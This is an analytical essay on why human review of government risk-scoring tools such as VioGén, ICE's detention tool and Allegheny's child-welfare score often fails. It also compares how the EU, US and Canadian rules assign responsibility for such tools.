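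In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her as low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the Times found that the police had interviewed neither. Seven weeks after the beating, her husband killed her. Talking to the school might have given the officer a reason to raise the rating.

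Such conversations take time. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers deferred to VioGén more when the pandemic increased their workload. The caseload has kept growing, from 92,000 active cases in 2024 to 111,166 active and supervised cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

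A second reviewer does not always help. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, whom VioGén had rated at negligible risk, asked a judge for a restraining order against her husband. The judge could have acted as a check on VioGén, but instead refused the order, citing its rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state.

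In Spain, a specialist police unit must report every killing or attempted killing to VioGén's administrators. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that in December 2026 the ministry was preparing a new protocol after analysing dozens of these cases. This feedback can improve the questionnaire, but it may not reach the officer who accepted the rating.

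*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén in October because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk. This low share is weak evidence of error, since it was about 0.9% in 2021 and 0.2% in 2015. An independent audit would be more informative, but the ministry did not approve Eticas's offer of a free, confidential one in 2018, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

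### An agency that removed one of the answers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adopted a risk tool in 2012 to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. The tool was meant to reduce detention. It rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor (Koulish and Evans 2021, *Punishing with Impunity*). A supervisor reviewed every recommendation and made the final decision. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015.

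On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation too, and changed the tool so that it referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors without a recommendation. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compares decisions before and after that date. The share of people released, including those released on bond, suddenly fell from around 10% to around 5%. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed overnight, so the software change probably caused the drop. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors partly offset this by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

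Before the change, these officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Automation bias would not produce such a one-sided pattern. It seems more likely that officers followed the advice when it matched what their agency wanted. Hausman suggests that they lacked the independence of judges, while Koulish and Evans blame a punitive culture within ICE.

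A single override rate would not show this pattern. Suppose a tool recommends release for 10 of 100 people and detention for the other 90. If officers reverse six of the releases and none of the detentions, their override rate is 6%, ten times the Polish rate, but every override changes a release to a detention.

ICE's managers could therefore change policy by editing software, even though a supervisor still decided every case. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, an officer who wanted to release someone had to override the software manually. Koulish and Evans found that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, regardless of risk.

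Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing option from that of changes to the scores for absconding. It is also unclear how accurate the tool was originally. Evans and Koulish (2020), who first published the algorithm in *Manipulating Risk*, argued that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did.

### Checks that lacked evidence or came too late

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had received a high score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority found that using it was unlawful discrimination.

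An official who knows only that a file is risky has to look for anything wrong with it, and a complicated file often contains some small fault. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The review could therefore turn an unexplained suspicion into a large debt. There appears to be no published override rate, and such a rate would mean little because the model flagged files for review without producing a finding that officials could reject.

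Human review may still work when reviewers aren't given the reasons for a score. Like the Dutch officials, the social workers in Grimon and Mills's successful field trial saw only a number, but they had other information about each family. They were also deciding whether a child needed protection, while the Dutch officials were looking for grounds to take money back.

In Britain, the tax authority HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 because Home Office travel records suggested they had left the country for good. The check matched databases and did not require machine learning. The records were incomplete. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the records included their departure but not their return.

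During a trial of the scheme, HMRC had used a simple check that could have caught many of these errors: whether the parent was still paying tax on wages from a British job. It dropped this check from the national scheme to speed up the process. There is no sign that anyone examined each family's circumstances before payments stopped. Parents then received a letter asking them to prove that they still lived in Britain, which left the checking to the people accused, as Robodebt had done.

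After press reports that autumn, HMRC apologised, restored the employment check and promised to give parents a month to reply before it stopped their money. It later accepted that well over half of the families had still been entitled to the payments. The problem came to light within weeks because a missing payment is hard to overlook. HMRC already had the employment data and could have used it before anyone lost money, although the check would not have caught every error because some parents do not work.

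### Staff who noticed faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real cases comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect have seen a foster-care risk score, of the same kind used in Grimon and Mills's trial, when they decide whether the county should investigate. The county investigates the cases with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves a worker's decision not to.

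For a time, the software miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been, and reported in a 2020 paper that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else in the case. They still followed some of the faulty scores.

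This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers could compare a score with the one the same model would have produced from correct data, instead of having to judge it by what later happened to the child. But they could not use this comparison to find mistakes in the model itself, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction.

The workers had heard the caller describe the child's situation, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's records. A 2022 study of the same county found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. This reduction shows that staff were using their own judgment, but it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate.

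Judges disagree with risk scores much more often than police or job counsellors do. In Virginia, a tool identifies people convicted of non-violent offences who might safely avoid prison. Hausman reports that judges there rejected 57% of its recommendations for an alternative to prison and 27% of its recommendations against an alternative.

Judges' independence from algorithmic tools did not clearly improve the results. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending after Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool, partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. A judge may reasonably think that youth makes an offender less blameworthy, so some of these overrides were disagreements about the purpose of a sentence rather than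 attempts to correct a prediction. But in bail decisions, where the aim is mainly to predict, most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Comparing the working conditions

| Tool | What the reviewer could change | How often they did | Evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-seeker profiles | Any profile | 0.58% | No measure of wrong profiles |
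| Spain's VioGén | Could only raise the level | About 5% | 55 of 98 women later killed had negligible or low ratings |
| US immigration detention | Any recommendation | Over half of releases, almost no detentions | Releases halved after the software changed |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Investigated flagged files | No published figure | Regulator found unlawful discrimination |
| UK child benefit | No sign of individual review before payments stopped | – | Well over half of families still entitled |
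| Allegheny child welfare | Any score, with approval for the highest | More often when the score was faulty | Researchers recalculated the scores |
| Virginia sentencing | Any recommendation | 57% for alternatives to prison, 27% against | No overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending |

Access to evidence helps to explain the success in Allegheny. Staff there had information about the family that the model lacked, so a faulty score could look wrong to them. HMRC already had useful evidence but stopped consulting it. But access is not enough by itself, since Polish counsellors interviewed every person they profiled and still changed almost nothing.

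Workload affects whether officers use the evidence available to them. A Spanish officer is allowed to speak to neighbours and is supposed to seek out several sources, but an officer responsible for 100 women cannot do this thoroughly for each of them. A heavy workload may also discourage officers from correcting a woman's risk level upward, because that commits the police to more visits, even though it is the safer choice for the woman and probably for the officer's own career.

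How hard it is for staff to override a tool depends on their supervisors as well as the paperwork. Supervisors could block overrides at both Allegheny and ICE. Allegheny's staff asked for approval anyway and often got it, whereas ICE's supervisors overruled more releases as officers began to make more of them. Requiring approval may do little harm if supervisors are willing to grant it. An agency can check this by counting how many override requests its supervisors approve in each direction.

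Officers also face greater consequences for mistakenly releasing someone than for mistakenly detaining them. If an ICE officer releases someone who disappears, colleagues can trace the decision to that officer, but nobody will ever know if a person the officer detained would have attended every hearing.

The same problem distorts feedback. A detained person cannot abscond, so ICE cannot learn from its own detentions whether release would have been safe. An unemployed Pole whose profile excluded him from training might stay unemployed, which would make the profile look correct. In Britain, by contrast, families could prove they had never left, and HMRC soon had thousands of corrected cases to learn from. An agency that relies on complaints for feedback will hear much more about some errors than others.

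### How far these cases can be trusted

Effective review seems to need a reviewer with evidence from outside the tool, enough time to use it, and a supervisor who accepts disagreement with the tool in either direction. Feedback should also help, but none of these cases isolates its effect. Seven cases cannot establish how much each condition matters. Most of them are known because something went badly wrong, and agencies whose reviewers quietly corrected errors are less likely to attract journalists or researchers. The conditions also tend to occur together, since an agency that gives its staff little time may also discourage disagreement.

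Only the Allegheny study measured whether staff disagreed more when the tool was wrong, and it covered one office and one kind of fault. The ICE study is good evidence that changing a tool's advice changed decisions, but it doesn't show how many of those decisions were mistaken. The Polish and Spanish override rates have several possible explanations, including that the tools were often right.

None of these tools was a language model. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, lists chatbots built on language models among the systems that caseworkers must keep adapting their work to. But no audit or watchdog report from 2025 or 2026 appears to give the share of errors that officials catch when they review a language model's compliance judgments in live cases.

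A silent change like ICE's is easier to make with a language model. A supplier can update the model, or a manager can reword its instructions, and the advice may become stricter without anyone intending it. If reviewers keep agreeing with the tool at the same rate, as ICE's officers nearly did, their override rate won't reveal the change. To detect it, the agency would have to run the same old files through the tool before and after each change and compare the answers.

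## Assigning responsibility before a tool is used

When human review fails, the reviewer is closest to the mistake and easiest to blame. But somebody else chose the tool, set the workload and decided that a quick check would be enough. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should attach more responsibility to those earlier choices. Rules in the European Union, the United States and Canada already do this in part.

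### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stress that officials may override it, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He objects that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies depend on, and many of the experiments on automated advice support this view. Agencies often buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which Green points out is harder than their original job.

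He also thinks the policies make bad tools look acceptable. A legislature may permit a doubtful tool because a person will check the results, without ever asking whether the tool is good enough to use. Agencies can then praise the software and disclaim it at the same time. Austria's employment service promoted its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

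When something goes wrong, front-line staff tend to get the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had put such a system into use.

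His evidence applies less well to compliance judgments that a reviewer can check, such as a tool's report that an invoice is missing. Many of the studies he cites are about predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify when they are made.

### Justifying the tool first

Green would make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. Legislatures would ban some uses, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the tool has performed that task in tests. A reliable tool could make most decisions that need little discretion, but an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of it. For cases in between, people should decide, using the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

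The agency would also have to test the tool and its users together, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners, because a tool that does well alone can still lead its users to make bad decisions. None of the policies Green surveyed required this. The later child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills is close to the kind of test he wants, and its results favoured the tool.

The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report on what they want to use, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before deciding. Green suggests that federal agencies adapt the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and take account of public comments.

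Testing a tool before use costs money. Suppose reviewers get 20% of cases wrong, and an agency wants to know whether a tool would reduce this to 15%. By the usual statistical standards, staff would have to decide about 900 files with the tool and 900 without it. At 20 minutes a file, that is 600 hours, or 16 weeks' work for one person, and someone must also determine the correct decision for each file. A national benefits agency could manage this, but Mason City's school district, which had about three months to comply with the book law, probably could not. Small bodies could share tests, though a result from an office with plenty of time for each file may not hold in a busier one.

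Delay can also hurt people. If staff wrongly refuse 500 claims a month and a tool would reduce this to 300, a nine-month approval process leads to 1,800 avoidable refusals. But the agency cannot know how many claims the tool would wrongly refuse until it has tested it, and nine months of testing might have spared thousands of people in Michigan a false accusation of fraud. A small trial, in which staff investigate every case fully, would limit the harm from both delay and a faulty tool.

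Another reply to Green is that people want an official they can talk to, even one who catches few errors in the paperwork. A claimant can tell the official things that are not in the file, as the foster carer could have done. This is a good reason to keep appeals, and Green does not propose removing people from decisions. He objects to treating their presence as proof that a tool is safe. He also notes that a right to human review after a decision requires the injured person to ask for it.

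Public approval also makes responsibility harder to assign, because it adds another group of people to the decision. If an approved tool fails, the head of the agency can point to the council's vote, and the councillors can say they relied on the agency's report. The main value of public approval may be that the agency has to publish its evidence while there is still time to challenge it.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

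The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the supplier and the agency. It classes as "high-risk" many systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Three of its articles deal with oversight:

- **Article 14** requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
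- **Article 26** requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.
- **Article 27** requires a public body to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system. The assessment must cover how people will oversee the system and what the agency will do if the risks materialise.

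Under the Act, the agency is responsible as a body, and no senior official has to answer for the tool. The only individuals the agency has to select are the overseers. These articles do not expressly require the agency to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

A supplier or user that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities. In some countries, a regulator may therefore be able to fine the supplier but not the agency.

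The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a benefits agency's, from 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The delay took legal effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law that delayed the rules is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR.

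The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. In June, Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) reported that many of the standards, including those on human oversight, were expected by late 2026. The new law also replaces a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to take measures that support their learning. But it lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency would need such data for the kind of test that the English Court of Appeal expected of South Wales Police.

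### What US agencies have to sign

The American rules are instructions from the White House budget office to federal agencies. Vought (2025), in a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to test each high-impact tool and assess its effects before deployment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. After receiving any comments from that review, an official must sign to accept the risk.

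This rule is valuable because an official cannot easily claim ignorance of a warning attached to the document she signed. In Michigan, Stephen Geskey advised against letting MiDAS infer fraud from people's answers. Under such a rule, a reviewer who shared his concern could have presented it to whoever accepted the risk.

The memorandum also calls for officials to accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". This saves time, but the official who accepts the risk could have no power to fix the tool. However, only the agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a tool, and that officer cannot delegate the power.

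An agency that does not comply must stop using the tool. The memorandum sets no fine for the agency or penalty for the official. It also creates no rights for the public, so it gives a claimant no right to sue an agency for skipping the assessment.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet AI risk management requirements. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and some did not reply. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs supplied the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted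 no update.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from extra work. This may have been correct, since the two tools Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But the agency that would have to do the work also decides whether it is necessary.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada assigns responsibility to a more senior official. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister who runs a programme responsible for its automated system, unless the head of the department names someone else. The responsible official must publish an assessment that places the system at one of four levels.

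| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Outside experts to consult | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | None | Software may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term | At least one | Software may | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

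The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, and that it covers scores, summaries and recommendations the officer sees along the way. A department therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling its tool "decision support". But the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency (the national tax authority) or to systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly.

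After a breach, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, and a separate framework lists consequences for individuals as well as institutions. Compliance was slow at first. In the directive's early years, The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* found that only two tools had been through the required assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later proposed that the assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance.

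Responsibility could still become unclear. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends that chief data officers take a leading role in AI, while chief information officers continue to manage IT and data. The assistant deputy minister, chief data officer and chief information officer might each assume that another has checked the tool.

Robodebt might have fallen outside all three sets of rules. The EU and US definitions of AI exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. Canada's directive covers such software if it assists or replaces judgment, but not if it only automates a calculation. Officials would probably have described dividing a year's income by 26 as a calculation, but the better view is that assuming equal pay in every fortnight was an unlawful judgment.

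### A named owner

Naming one official as the owner of each tool counters psychological diffusion of responsibility, because the owner cannot assume that somebody else is watching it. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the bystander experiments, in which people who thought they were alone acted sooner than those who thought others were present. Naming an owner also settles who must look for other victims after the agency discovers an error.

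The owner needs the power to pause the tool without asking permission. An owner who lacks it is likely to become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Owners also change jobs. Sharon Moffett-Massey became director of Michigan's unemployment agency six months after MiDAS began making fraud findings. A new owner should have to either read the test results and accept the risk, or stop the tool.

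### Logs and planted errors

Logs help with the problem of many hands, since an investigator can use them to see what each person contributed. For a language model, the agency should keep the prompt, the documents supplied, the model version, the output, any override and the reviewer's reason. The NEH case is good evidence that such records help, because the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers was central to the plaintiffs' success. These logs would not have included the briefings and unfinished legal advice that mattered most in Robodebt, so an agency should also record who approved the tool's rules and cut-offs, and what warnings those people had received.

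The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many benefit cases. MiDAS, for example, searched six years of past claims. Agencies should keep logs for at least as long as they can reopen a case.

To measure the catch rate, which logs do not show, the agency can plant old files with known errors among the reviewers' normal work and remove them before any letter goes out. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The agency should also plant files that the tool got right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them.

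Errors planted to test reviewers should be about as rare as real ones. In a simulated baggage-search experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An agency that fills a test batch with errors will therefore probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

This measure works against the diffusion of responsibility among reviewers by making them answer for their accuracy instead of their speed. It can also protect them. If a manager knows that reviewers catch only a third of errors when given four minutes a file, and keeps that limit, the manager cannot fairly blame the next mistake on a reviewer's carelessness.

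### Telling the signatory

Before signing a finding, an official should know that a tool produced it, how often the tool is wrong in similar cases, and what the reviewer checked. The acting chair of the NEH did not know that ChatGPT had supplied reasons for cancellations issued in his name. Disclosure addresses the moral crumple zone by giving the person who will take the blame a chance to refuse to sign.

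Disclosing the tool's error rate may have little effect on accuracy, since there is little evidence that general warnings help people spot bad advice. It also makes the signatory easier to blame, because once she knows that a fifth of the tool's refusals are wrong, she can no longer say she trusted it innocently. If she has 54 seconds for each letter, knowing the error rate does not make her better able to help. She should therefore also have the right to return a batch of files unsigned.

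### Contracts that allow inspection

Secrecy creates a public accountability gap, in which the agency cannot explain its own decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat addresses this by requiring departments that use proprietary software to obtain every released version. The government must also keep the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. The US memorandum is less strict, allowing an agency without access to the code or model to test a tool by submitting questions and examining the answers.

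That is enough to count errors, but it would not have helped the Houston teachers much, because they needed to know how the software had calculated a particular score. Agencies have to obtain inspection rights before they sign the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Even then, as in Houston, an agency may find no supplier willing or able to comply.

### Public registers

Registers also address the public accountability gap, though they help journalists and auditors more than individual claimants. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most US agencies to list their uses of AI each year and report any waivers. FedScoop could not have discovered that agencies had reclassified tools if the agencies had not published successive versions of these lists. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) says Canada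 also has a public register.

A published statement is useful only if people can find it. Region (2026) reported in February that many Australian agencies had made their mandatory AI statements hard to find, a year after the requirement took effect. A register also cannot show whether a tool affected a particular claimant's case, so the claimant's decision letter should include that information.

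### Compensation without proof of fault

The foster carer's case is the best argument for paying compensation without proof of fault, because the agency wrongly refused her claim although nobody had behaved badly. A fixed payment would keep the claimant from bearing the loss, though it would not close the responsibility gap by finding someone to blame. It would also help where many people each contributed a little to the error, because the claimant would not have to prove which of them was at fault. Michigan's Supreme Court went part of the way in *Bauserman* by making the state itself liable, but claimants still had to prove a violation of their constitutional rights.

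Who pays largely determines whether such payments weaken prevention, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear. If an agency made 2,000 wrong refusals a year and owed £300 for each, it would pay £600,000. Extra reviewers who cost £250,000 and prevented half of the errors would reduce those payments by £300,000, saving the agency £50,000 overall. If the legislature made the payments instead, as Michigan's did, the agency would save nothing by hiring the reviewers.

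Making the agency pay from its own budget would also give it a reason to deny its mistakes. An independent tribunal or ombudsman should therefore be able to order the payment. When one error reveals a fault in the tool, the agency should have to find and pay everyone else the fault affected, including those who never complained.
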